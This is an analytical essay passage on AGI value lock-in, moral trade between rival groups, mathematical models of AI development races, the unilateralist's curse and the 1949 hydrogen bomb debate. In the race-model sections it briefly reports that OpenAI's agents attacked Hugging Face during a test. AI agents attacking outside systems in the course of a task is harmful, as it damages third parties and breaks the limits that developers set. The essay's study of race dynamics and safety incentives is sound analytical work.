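Lock-in is a state in which one set of values or institutions becomes practically impossible to change. Past rulers could not achieve it for long, because they died, their successors had other ideas, or rebels or foreign armies overthrew their governments. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human mental work) could remove these causes of change. People could preserve a detailed record of their values and build AI institutions that would pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

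Digital records can last because an institution can keep many copies and correct any that differ. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of an error in a particular place in a given year, and the institution corrects every copy to match the majority at the end of each year. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong in a given year is about 0.03%. With five it is about 0.001%, and it keeps falling quickly as copies are added. This works only if errors are independent, since a design fault or an attacker could affect every copy at once.

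AI systems that shared the preserved values could then run the government and the army. They would not age, and the institution could check later decisions against the original record. The institution would also need enough power to defeat any rival. Finnveden and his co-authors show that this might become possible, but not that anyone will do it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, called lock-in a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. He wrote in *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it.

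Even a modest chance of lock-in gives rivals a reason to hurry. A developer who expects an authoritarian state to fix its values permanently may decide to build superintelligence first, and the state may reason the same way about the developer. Most people would see a permanent guarantee of human control as protection, but someone who hoped for AI successors would see it as locking in the wrong values. Even people who sincerely wanted a long reflection might conclude that they had to win first to ensure it happened.

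MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against this conclusion for most individuals. They imagine someone with a billionth of the world's power who manages to increase it a hundredfold. If nobody else will ever share that person's values, the extra power might improve the future, as that person judges it, by about a millionth of what complete power could achieve. If people's values will eventually converge, they argue, the same person could probably do more good by working to prevent extinction or to improve the future for everyone. The argument does not apply to anyone who could multiply their power enormously, which could include the head of a company that might build the first superintelligence. It therefore offers little reassurance about the people best placed to lock something in.

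### Trading instead of agreeing

Groups with different goals can still prefer a bargain to a fight. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives that name to exchanges made possible by differences in people's moral views. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares most about poverty, so she agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for the deal, although neither has changed the other's mind.

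The same could happen on a much larger scale. Suppose one group cares mostly about the region around Earth, where it wants people to live recognisably human lives. Another cares mostly about distant galaxies, where it wants to create vast numbers of happy digital minds. The first assigns 0.9 of all value to the nearby region and 0.1 to the distant one, and the second does the opposite. If they split each region evenly, each group gets half of both:

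0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

If each instead takes all of the region it prefers and none of the other, it gets:

1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9

| Arrangement | Value to the first group | Value to the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Split each region evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Give each group the region it prefers | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Give everything to the first group | 1 | 0 |

The groups gain because they disagree about which region matters. If both assigned 0.9 to the nearby region, any gain for one would be an equal loss for the other. Groups with similar values may therefore find it harder to trade than groups with very different ones. For example, two sects that want to devote the same temple to different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist who doesn't care about the temple. If the target is narrow, Forethought considers partial agreement followed by trade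 the most likely route to a near-ideal future.

A good bargain would also weaken the reason to act first. Suppose the first group to try for complete control has a 70% chance of getting it, and otherwise its rival does. If complete control is worth 1 and having none is worth 0, trying is worth 0.7 on average. Without a bargain, the group can expect at most 0.5 from waiting, so it would do better to try even if it were sure its rival would wait. With the bargain, waiting is worth 0.9 if the rival waits too, and 0.3 if the rival tries first. The group should wait as long as it thinks the chance of its rival moving first is below one in three. This calculation leaves out the chance that a hurried attempt destroys everything, which would make waiting better still.

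So far moral trade has mostly involved votes. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped supporters of different candidates in different states swap votes so that both sides expected a better result. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to let Republicans and Democrats cancel each other's donations and send the money to charity. It closed before making any exchanges, probably because of unresolved questions about election law. These cases are tiny compared with a bargain over the whole future, and the people involved could rely on courts and established rules.

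### Where trade breaks down

Some choices are hard to divide. Ord considers two people who could achieve more by working together but prefer different projects. Suppose each values working alone at 0.5, working together on their own project at 1, and working together on the other person's project at 0.4, so neither would agree to join the other's project. Tossing a coin would give each of them an average of 0.7, so both should accept the toss. If the opportunity came up every week, they could take turns. Alternatively, the winner could give money to a cause the loser cared about.

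These remedies work less well for deciding whether to build superintelligence. People can't take turns if the first turn is irreversible. Someone who thinks building it would kill everyone would accept a coin toss only if it made building less likely, which would give the people who want to build a reason to refuse. Someone who expects to die if it is built would also have no use for a side payment.

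People could also exploit differences in values to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. Whether or not he gives in, he may wish she had never been able to threaten him. Carrying out a threat could do more harm than a trade does good. Suppose the second group in the earlier example thinks suffering is ten times as bad as an equal amount of happiness is good. If its rival used 5% of all resources to create suffering, the second group would lose about 0.5. That would leave it with 0.4 after the trade, less than it would have had from an even split without threats. Refusing to give in might discourage threats, but only if the people making them believed that the other side would refuse.

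Even a fair bargain needs someone to enforce it. Ord distinguishes trust that the other side is keeping its promise from trust that it wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. Paul can ask Victoria for her donation receipts, but he can't easily prove that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian without the deal. Repeated dealings help with the first kind of trust, because someone who cheats loses future trades. Deposits that each side forfeits if it cheats also help. Neither would help much if breaking the bargain once gave one side permanent control of everything.

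Strong moral principles wouldn't necessarily make a group keep its promises. Ord points out that under most forms of consequentialism, the view that only results matter morally, a person should break an unenforced promise if doing so led to better results and didn't damage their reputation. In the earlier example, the second group might sincerely promise to leave Earth alone and later decide that it could create more happiness by using Earth as well.

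MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that superintelligence could make contracts impossible to break. That would help only if both groups trusted the system enforcing them and the weaker group still had something to bargain with. Otherwise, a majority could ban what a minority valued most, even if the majority would lose very little by allowing it. So rivals who wanted such a contract would have to agree on its enforcer before either became strong enough to act without the other's consent.

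## How well-meaning rivals can make the result less safe

Rivals who can't agree on a bargain may not be careful even if they all want to avoid a disaster. In simple mathematical models of a race, teams that would prefer to be safe cut their precautions to avoid losing. A separate argument shows that people who care only about the common good will do harmful things too often if any one of them can act alone. We can't use either to estimate how likely an AI disaster is, but both help identify what makes a rivalry dangerous.

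### Why a careful team cuts corners

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level alone determines the risk of disaster. If that level is 0.7, the winner's AI has a 70% chance of working well and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

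| Outcome | Value to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI works well | 1 |
| A rival wins and the rival's AI works well | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

Here e is enmity, which measures how much worse a team rates a rival's safe success than its own. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's safe success would be as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer the disaster.

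Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level s. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth just under s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore stays behind as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

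s = the smaller of 1 and Δ/e

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. With the same lead, the leader's safety rises to 0.5 when enmity is 0.4, and the leader can be completely safe when enmity is 0.2 or less.

Only the follower's enmity matters here, so a leader that wants to be careful should care how its rivals would feel about losing to it. A reliable bargain like the earlier one over nearby and distant regions, in which each group got 0.9 of what it wanted regardless of which was stronger, would lower enmity to 0.1. A lead of 0.2 would then be enough for a team to choose complete safety.

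### Distrust between teams with the same goal

In the 2013 model, the follower knows how safe the leader is. Real rivals often doubt each other's precautions. A small extension, which is not in the paper, allows for this. Suppose the follower believes in only a fraction d of the leader's safety. Letting the leader win then seems to be worth d × s(1 − e), and the follower stays behind only if

s ≤ Δ / (1 − d(1 − e))

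Distrust therefore has the same effect as raising enmity from e to 1 − d(1 − e). Suppose two teams want the same result, so e is 0, but the follower credits the leader with only half its actual safety, so d is 0.5. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety falls from 1 to 0.4. The follower thinks the leader has a 20% chance of success and that it could do about as well itself.

| Share of the leader's safety the follower believes in | Leader's safety at enmity 0 | At enmity 0.4 | At enmity 1 |
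|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Half | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A follower who doesn't trust the leader at all has the same effect as a sworn enemy. This fits Young's (2025) suggestion in *Who's Driving?* that who controls advanced AI might matter less than how people handle the fight for control. It also fits Jacob Coxon's complaint that Anthropic raced because it trusted nobody else to behave responsibly.

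The distrust may be justified. If the leader's precautions are only half as good as it believes, its true safety is 0.2, not 0.4. Rivals therefore need good evidence about each other's precautions rather than blind trust. Embedded evaluators might provide that evidence.

In this model, a follower that sincerely thinks precautions are unnecessary can do as much damage as an enemy. If it has even a slight preference for winning, it will drop all its precautions, because it sees no harm in doing so. The leader can then win only if its own safety is no higher than its lead, which is 0.2 in this example.

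### What rivals know about each other

Knowing where they stand may not make rivals compete more calmly. Armstrong and colleagues compare three settings that differ in what teams know. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They think this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In the second, each team knows only its own capability, and in the third, every team knows every team's capability.

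The table applies their formulas to two pairs of teams. The first pair are bitter enemies, and their capabilities can differ by much more than either could gain by cutting corners on safety. The second pair are less hostile, but cutting corners can easily decide the race.

| Two teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each knows its own | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
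| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Both pairs are safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, so the winner takes risks only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, even two very strong teams will take risks if they are close together, which makes public knowledge more dangerous than private knowledge for the first pair. Public knowledge is safer for the second pair, whose capabilities are always low, because it sometimes reveals a lead big enough to discourage the follower.

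#### Adding luck

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, so a tiny advantage can decide everything. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post, blames unrealistic assumptions for the grim result of a similarly simple race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, remove this assumption. Their paper grew out of a 2022 draft for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

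P = exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

The number m is the race's decisiveness. When m is 0, each state has an even chance of winning. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins about 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the smaller of 1 and Δ/e, as in the 2013 model, and the follower's approaches (1 − e) times the leader's. With an enmity e of 0.4 and a lead Δ of 0.2, the leader's safety approaches 0.5 and the follower's approaches 0.3.

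Emery-Xu and colleagues find that decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety is more likely to win them. They also find that making capabilities public raises the risk only in highly decisive races. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.9, openness is riskier only when m, the measure of decisiveness, exceeds about 6. In less decisive races, close rivals gain little by cutting corners, and rivals who learn they are far apart compete less.

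They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. In both cases people took risks to beat a rival who was not as close as they thought. But the researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are not independent tests of it.

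The model can also account for the loser's precautions. If both states' tests can cause a disaster, each state slows down just as much by being careful but provides only part of the safety, so it has less reason to be careful. When nobody knows any state's capability, enmity is 1 and both sides contribute equally to safety, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's mattered, unless the race is mild enough for complete safety. This version fits AI better than the original because an accident can happen before anyone has won the race. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a company that is behind could have a similar accident.

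### When better safety methods backfire

In the models so far, each team makes one choice and the race ends. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states that can wait and learn. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or hold off. States learn more over time, and a state that has fully mastered the technology can use it safely.

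Stafford and colleagues find that a safety improvement can make a disaster more likely. In one of their examples, where enmity is 0.3, two rival states both avoid deploying the most powerful version if doing so carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind holds back, but both states use the powerful version if they draw level. Below 17%, both always use the most powerful version they have. So researchers who cut the risk from 21% to 16% would make each deployment safer but could raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. Larger improvements still help, because once both states are using the powerful version, making it safer can only reduce the risk.

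This is a problem for any plan that lets developers advance as their safety methods improve, including Amodei's and OpenAI's. A company with a monitoring technique that catches most misbehaviour might train a model it otherwise wouldn't have. That would be reasonable if the technique made the model safe enough, but in a race the company may settle for less. A fixed minimum safety standard would partly prevent this, since a modest improvement wouldn't be enough to get permission.

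The draft also contradicts the 2013 model's claim that a larger lead always makes a race safer. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners. A runner far behind gives up, and one level with the leader has a fair chance without cheating. A runner somewhat behind may be the most tempted to take a shortcut. In their model, this happens when enmity is high and the follower's cruder technology still has a decent chance of winning. The race then becomes safer if the follower catches up.

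Measures meant to keep China behind could therefore have different effects depending on how far behind it ends up and how much it fears an American victory. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their model as a basis for trying to adjust the gap, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. Higher enmity never lowers the risk in their model or in the 2013 model.

### Whether fewer developers would be safer

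In the 2013 model, more teams usually means more danger. Among bitter enemies with capabilities from 0 to 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 0% to 60% when no team knows any capability, including its own, and from 42% to 67% when every team knows them all. The exception is when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than skimping on safety. The winner of a larger field is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

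*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more on speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects the arrival of AGI to leave it worse off.

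In a simplified example, four equally matched firms are racing to build AGI. Success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, a disaster is worth −100 to every firm, and the chance of disaster is 30%. Each firm then expects 0.7 × 25 − 30, or −12.5, so all four would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that quit while the others continued would expect −30, because it could no longer win and would still suffer in a disaster. With only two firms, each would expect 0.7 × 50 − 30, or 5, so both would be better off racing than if nobody built AGI. The example holds the risk constant, whereas in the researchers' model extra firms also raise it.

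This could explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. It also complicates the accusation that companies ask for regulation only to protect themselves. Bueno de Mesquita says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Their support would be partly self-interested, but it could also benefit the public.

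Limiting each firm's resources, such as computing power, always delays AGI in this model, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on the number of firms. With only a few, extra resources may improve safety because firms can put more into both speed and safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A cautious public project could also help by encouraging private firms to be more careful.

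However, one of the same economists had earlier found instead that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that additional ones make everyone less reckless (Polborn, 2025). In that model, all players end up equally active, and only the most reckless player determines what level they can settle on. Both the case for merging developers into a few large ones and Zuckerberg's case for having many therefore depend heavily on how one models the race. Going from two developers to one would remove the race in any of these models, but one developer would have more power than most people want anyone to hold.

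| Model | How a team wins | What its teams can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The highest score always wins | Get lucky, or wait and learn |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | A higher score improves the odds | Wait and learn |
| Stafford and colleagues | Deploying first, with better odds for more powerful versions | Choose how fast they learn |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Spending more on speed improves the odds | Escape a disaster by leaving the race |

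#### Whether one company can slow the others down

In the 2013 model, a leader that raises its safety above Δ/e loses because the follower overtakes it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to being more cautious, its rivals should slow down too. The results differ partly because a small concession can't guarantee a rival's victory in their model. Anthropic's six-week delay could therefore tempt its competitors to overtake it or allow them to slow down. Whether they speed up or slow down by the spring of 2027 will give some indication of which model fits better, although they may also change pace for other reasons. The delay also isn't much of a binding commitment, since Amodei called Anthropic's measures experiments.

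Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that the race can stop only if the racers themselves bear the losses from ruin, and calculates how much liability would make waiting worthwhile. This is consistent with the four firms above, which raced even though a disaster would hurt them, because that disaster hurts a firm even if it quits, whereas liability would hurt only firms that took part. If each racing firm faced an extra penalty of 25 whenever the race ended in disaster, its expected payoff from racing would fall by 7.5 to −20, while its payoff from quitting would stay at −30, so it would still race. The penalty would have to exceed about 58 before the firm quit.

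### When any one of them can act alone

The race models assume that each team would at least slightly prefer to win. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) describe a problem that can arise even if everyone cares only about the common good. The curse is that when any one of several actors can do something alone, harmful acts happen too often, because the person who acts is usually the one who most overestimates the benefits.

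One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

The mathematics is simple. Suppose an act would do harm, and its true value is one standard deviation below zero. Each actor estimates that value with a random error whose standard deviation is also one. An actor wrongly concludes that the act is worthwhile if the error is more than one standard deviation in the act's favour, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N independent actors makes this mistake is

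P = 1 − (1 − 0.16)ᴺ

Using the more exact figure of 15.9%, the probability is 58% for five actors and 97% for 20. Nobody in the example is selfish or careless, and each actor is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic.

The same problem occurs in reverse if any one actor can block something good. If an act's true value is one standard deviation above zero and all five actors must agree, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly refuse. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that every signatory must ratify. A rule requiring every major government to approve each new frontier model would protect people from one overconfident developer, but it would also let one overcautious or self-interested government withhold a useful model from everyone.

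#### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which well-meaning people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They describe several ways to follow it. People can share their evidence and reasoning, though they may still disagree afterwards, as the forecasters did after eight weeks. They can also correct their own estimates. Anyone about to act alone should ask what it would mean if nobody else thought the act worthwhile, just as a sensible bidder at an auction asks why nobody else would pay as much.

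In one calculation, possible acts are as likely to be good as bad, and each of four people has the power to act. Each should then act only if they estimate the benefit to be at least about one standard deviation above zero. This rule would cut the chance of the harmful act in the example from about 50% to 9%, but the four would also miss some good opportunities.

People can also keep their own opinions and let the group decide. They could follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go and act on the result. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action. The table shows how well some of these rules would work for the five actors in the original example.

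| Who decides | Chance that they take the harmful step |
|---|---|
| Each actor alone | 58% |
| One actor on behalf of all five | 16% |
| A majority vote | 3% |
| The average of all five estimates | 1% |

Choosing who gets a vote is harder. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to take an action only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. Leaving them out favours those who like the idea. A vote among frontier developers would have this flaw, because it would exclude everyone who thought it wrong to found such a company. The researchers also ask whether someone who plans to ignore the result should get a vote, and they worry that their principle could help already powerful groups cooperate. An agreement among companies on their own pace would raise the same worry.

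#### Mavericks and whistleblowers

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support them. Dissidents who ignored the majority started much of what people now call progress. The principle of conformity seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they admit is embarrassing. They suggest that humanity may have been lucky, because many separate gambles on science were in effect one large gamble that paid off. Alternatively, people may once have been so deferential that the unilateralist's curse helped to offset their deference. If people are still that deferential, removing the curse could make things worse.

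Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, is another awkward case. Most officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that Ellsberg might have won the imaginary vote if it had included the public. Employees who report danger at their own AI company also act alone. A rule that discouraged them along with reckless developers would remove one of the few ways outsiders learn about such dangers.

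*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, argues that many other pressures already stop people from acting alone, including loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. It favors arguing about specific harms over deferring to the majority as a general rule. One commenter answers that technology increasingly has irreversible global effects, so a habit that served people well in the past may not be safe now. Another suggests that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which keeps the benefit of independent opinions without letting the most optimistic person decide for everyone.

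Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions already deal with the problem in many fields. A researcher who finds a promising but possibly dangerous drug should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the danger. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated fields and small chances of enormous harm, and he expected future AI to meet all three conditions. By this reasoning, AI developers have good reason to doubt their own judgement until a regulator has the power to block models. Such a regulator would do for AI what clinical trials do for drugs, and developers would then have less need to doubt themselves.

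### How well this describes AI developers

In the race models, being first is extremely valuable. So far it hasn't been decisive in AI, where leads have been short and the companies behind have stayed in business. This could change if recursive self-improvement lets a small lead grow quickly. Developers who expect that will behave as though the race is decisive even if they are wrong. Amodei's proposed waiting period could help by making a small lead less valuable.

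Precautions often slow a company down, as they did Anthropic. But some safety work also improves the product, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did for chatbots, and a company has no reason to skimp on such work. Zuckerberg's argument that users will reward well-behaved agents is strongest for this kind of work.

The assumption that a disaster hurts every team equally fits extinction, but not smaller accidents. The Hugging Face attack, for example, mainly harmed Hugging Face. A company that expects others to suffer most of the damage has even less reason to be careful than the teams in these models, unless it has to pay for the harm.

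Teams in the 2013 model also feel the same enmity towards every rival, while real developers fear some rivals much more than others. Suppose a leader is 0.05 ahead of a friendly company with an enmity of 0.1, and 0.2 ahead of a hostile one with an enmity of 0.8. The leader could be 50% safe if the friendly company were its only rival, but only 25% safe if it faced the hostile one. With both in the race, the limit is 25%, even though the hostile company is further behind. An agreement among friendly American companies might therefore do little for safety if a hostile developer abroad were close enough to overtake them.

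*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it to start. If this is right, Americans who cut corners on safety to beat China could be repeating the mistake Einstein regretted, which was to urge American work on an atomic bomb for fear that Germany would build one first. But China's intentions could change, and outsiders may not find out promptly.

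Rendall and colleagues also note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Developers therefore know something about their rivals' progress, but much less than the public setting assumes. Publishing evidence of a company's precautions should reduce distrust, but publishing evidence that two companies are level could make them race harder. OpenAI's perplexity scores are evidence of capability, so publishing them alone could make a close race more dangerous, though it may be worthwhile if they help rivals agree on a limit.

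The unilateralist's curse fits the decision to publish a model's weights, which any developer can make for its own model, better than the decision to train a frontier model, which few can afford. Falling costs would let more developers train one. Developers also don't act purely for the common good, since their investors and ambitions give them further reasons to go ahead.

Their errors aren't independent either, since they read the same research and hire one another's staff. If five developers always made the same error, they would act as one, and the chance of the harmful act would fall from 58% to 16%. But people who choose to build AI are probably also more optimistic about it than other people. If that shared optimism raised every estimate by one standard deviation, each developer would have a 50% chance of approving the harmful act, and the chance that at least one did would be about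 97%. A majority vote among them would reduce this only to 50%, because voting cancels out individual errors but not a shared bias. To correct that bias, the vote would have to include people who had chosen not to build AI.

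## The hydrogen bomb dispute, 1949 to 1954

In late 1949, American scientists and officials argued over whether to build a hydrogen bomb, a weapon that might be a thousand times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. This was a disagreement among experts on the same side of a real race, whereas each team in the race models has a single opinion. Many of the experts had built the atomic bomb together, and almost all wanted to protect the country from the Soviet Union, but each group came to think that the other's advice would endanger the country.

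Atomic bombs get their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, would use a fission bomb to heat forms of hydrogen until their atoms fused. Nobody knew in 1949 how to ignite deuterium, one of these forms, but it is cheap, so once engineers had learned how, they could make the bomb bigger by adding more.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American officials expected. The Atomic Energy Commission was the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of its five members, urged his colleagues to respond with an effort on the scale of the wartime atomic project. The Commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos.

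### What the advisers opposed

Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee (1949) met in Washington at the end of October. They recommended making more fissile material and more atomic bombs for battlefield use, so they weren't objecting to nuclear weapons as such. They also strongly favoured the "booster", which uses a little fusion to make a fission bomb more efficient. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, within five years.

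All eight opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. They hoped the world could avoid the weapon and did not want the United States to take the lead in developing it. They expected its use to kill enormous numbers of civilians, because it was too powerful to use only against military targets. They also thought the only way to find out whether a design worked was to build and explode one.

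They doubted that the Super would give the country much military advantage either. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the bomb's energy, so the area of damage grows more slowly than the energy:

ratio of areas = (ratio of energies)^(2/3)

A bomb with 1,000 times the energy therefore devastates about 100 times the area, and one with 100 times the energy devastates about 22 times the area. These figures agree with the committee's estimate of 20 to 100 times. A hundred ordinary atomic bombs, spread out, could do about as much damage as one very large Super, and the United States already had more than a hundred.

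The eight split over what the United States should promise. Six, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the weapon. They hoped the American example would help limit "the totality of war". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics, condemned the Super even more strongly, as "an evil thing considered in any light". But they wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and according to the committee's report, their renunciation was conditional on the Soviet response.

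| | The majority | Fermi and Rabi | Strauss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the United States should do | Renounce the Super unconditionally | Renounce it if the Soviet Union does too | Build it as fast as possible |
| How it would know what the Soviet Union was doing | Its promise would not depend on knowing | Detect any test from a distance | Assume that Soviet work was under way |
| What would protect it from a Soviet Super | Its atomic bombs | Its atomic bombs | A Super of its own |

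Peter Galison and Barton Bernstein point out in *In Any Light* (1989) that if atomic bombs were an adequate answer to a Soviet Super, Fermi and Rabi needed to explain why the United States should build its own once the Soviet Union had one. The committee's members also never explained why they had supported slow work on the weapon since 1947 and now opposed it.

The committee's near-unanimity is weaker evidence than eight independent judgements would have been, because the members persuaded one another over a weekend. On 21 October Oppenheimer had written that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", and on the Saturday of the meeting Fermi still thought that scientists had to explore it. By Sunday both had signed statements against it. Conant had argued against it on moral grounds throughout, and David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, thought the committee might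 have favoured the Super without Conant.

### The case for building it

Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, had worked on the Super since 1942. He wrote to Fermi in 1945 that if the weapon was possible, American scientists could delay it by some years but not prevent it. He also thought that international control would have a sounder basis if governments knew the full extent of the danger. In October 1949 he told his colleagues that they should either build a Super as early as possible or be reasonably confident that it would not work. If the Soviet Union demonstrated one first, he wrote, "our situation will be hopeless".

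Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, had opposed the Super on moral grounds in late 1945. After the Soviet test, he and his colleague Luis Alvarez lobbied in Washington for the weapon and for a large reactor to supply materials for it. Teller tried to recruit Hans Bethe, another leading bomb physicist, who was tempted. Then Bethe talked with his friend Victor Weisskopf about what a war with such bombs would be like. They agreed that even if the United States won, the world afterwards would not be one they wanted to preserve, and Bethe turned Teller down.

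Strauss's *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) made the fullest case for building the hydrogen bomb. Strauss thought the country should be as well armed as any possible enemy. He argued that Soviet scientists were capable of building the weapon, might have started years earlier and could be close to finishing. He didn't expect moral arguments to stop "a government of atheists". He thought the danger lay in human behaviour, not in the bomb's physical nature. If the United States gave the bomb up, he warned, the Soviet Union might be the only country to have it.

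Strauss also objected to a public renunciation because he expected the Kremlin to disbelieve it. He thought that if the United States reversed the decision during a crisis, other countries might take this as a sign that it intended to attack. He also corrected the Commission's warning to Truman that perhaps ten Supers could dangerously pollute the atmosphere, since later studies put the number at many hundreds.

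These are good objections to the majority's proposal but much weaker ones to Fermi and Rabi's, because a country that watches for tests doesn't have to trust the Kremlin's word. Strauss was also wrong about how close the Soviet Union was, although nobody in Washington could have known that.

### Truman's decision

Three of the five commissioners opposed the Super. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) advised that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson for a joint recommendation. On 31 January 1950 they met him for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when everyone nodded he said the United States had no choice. That day he told the public only that the Commission would continue its work. In March he secretly ordered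 an all-out effort.

McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described the meeting in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He thought Truman decided correctly on the choice he was given, between building the weapon and renouncing it unilaterally. But nobody presented Truman with Fermi and Rabi's alternative, which Bundy worked out as a ban on any fusion test large enough to leave traces in the air that other countries could detect. The ban would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, and scientists could have continued their theoretical work. Since nobody could be sure of having the weapon without testing it, a test ban would in practice have banned the weapon too.

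Secrecy was one reason nobody developed the idea. Truman wanted to decide before a public debate began. George Kennan, the State Department's senior planner on the subject, didn't know how many atomic bombs the country had. The advisers kept quiet as instructed, while supporters of the Super lobbied hard. Bundy also blames what he calls polarisation. He suspects that the lobbying so disgusted Oppenheimer that he opposed the Super completely, when he might have offered his opponents faster research in return for an attempt at a ban. Bundy was a friend of Oppenheimer's, so he had no obvious wish to fault him.

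The ban would have been harder to draft than Bundy suggests. Taken literally, it would have covered the booster, which the committee wanted to test in 1951. Negotiators would have had to find a limit that let both countries test boosters but nothing larger, or persuade American weapons designers to give up a programme that even Oppenheimer supported.

### A new design and a second laboratory

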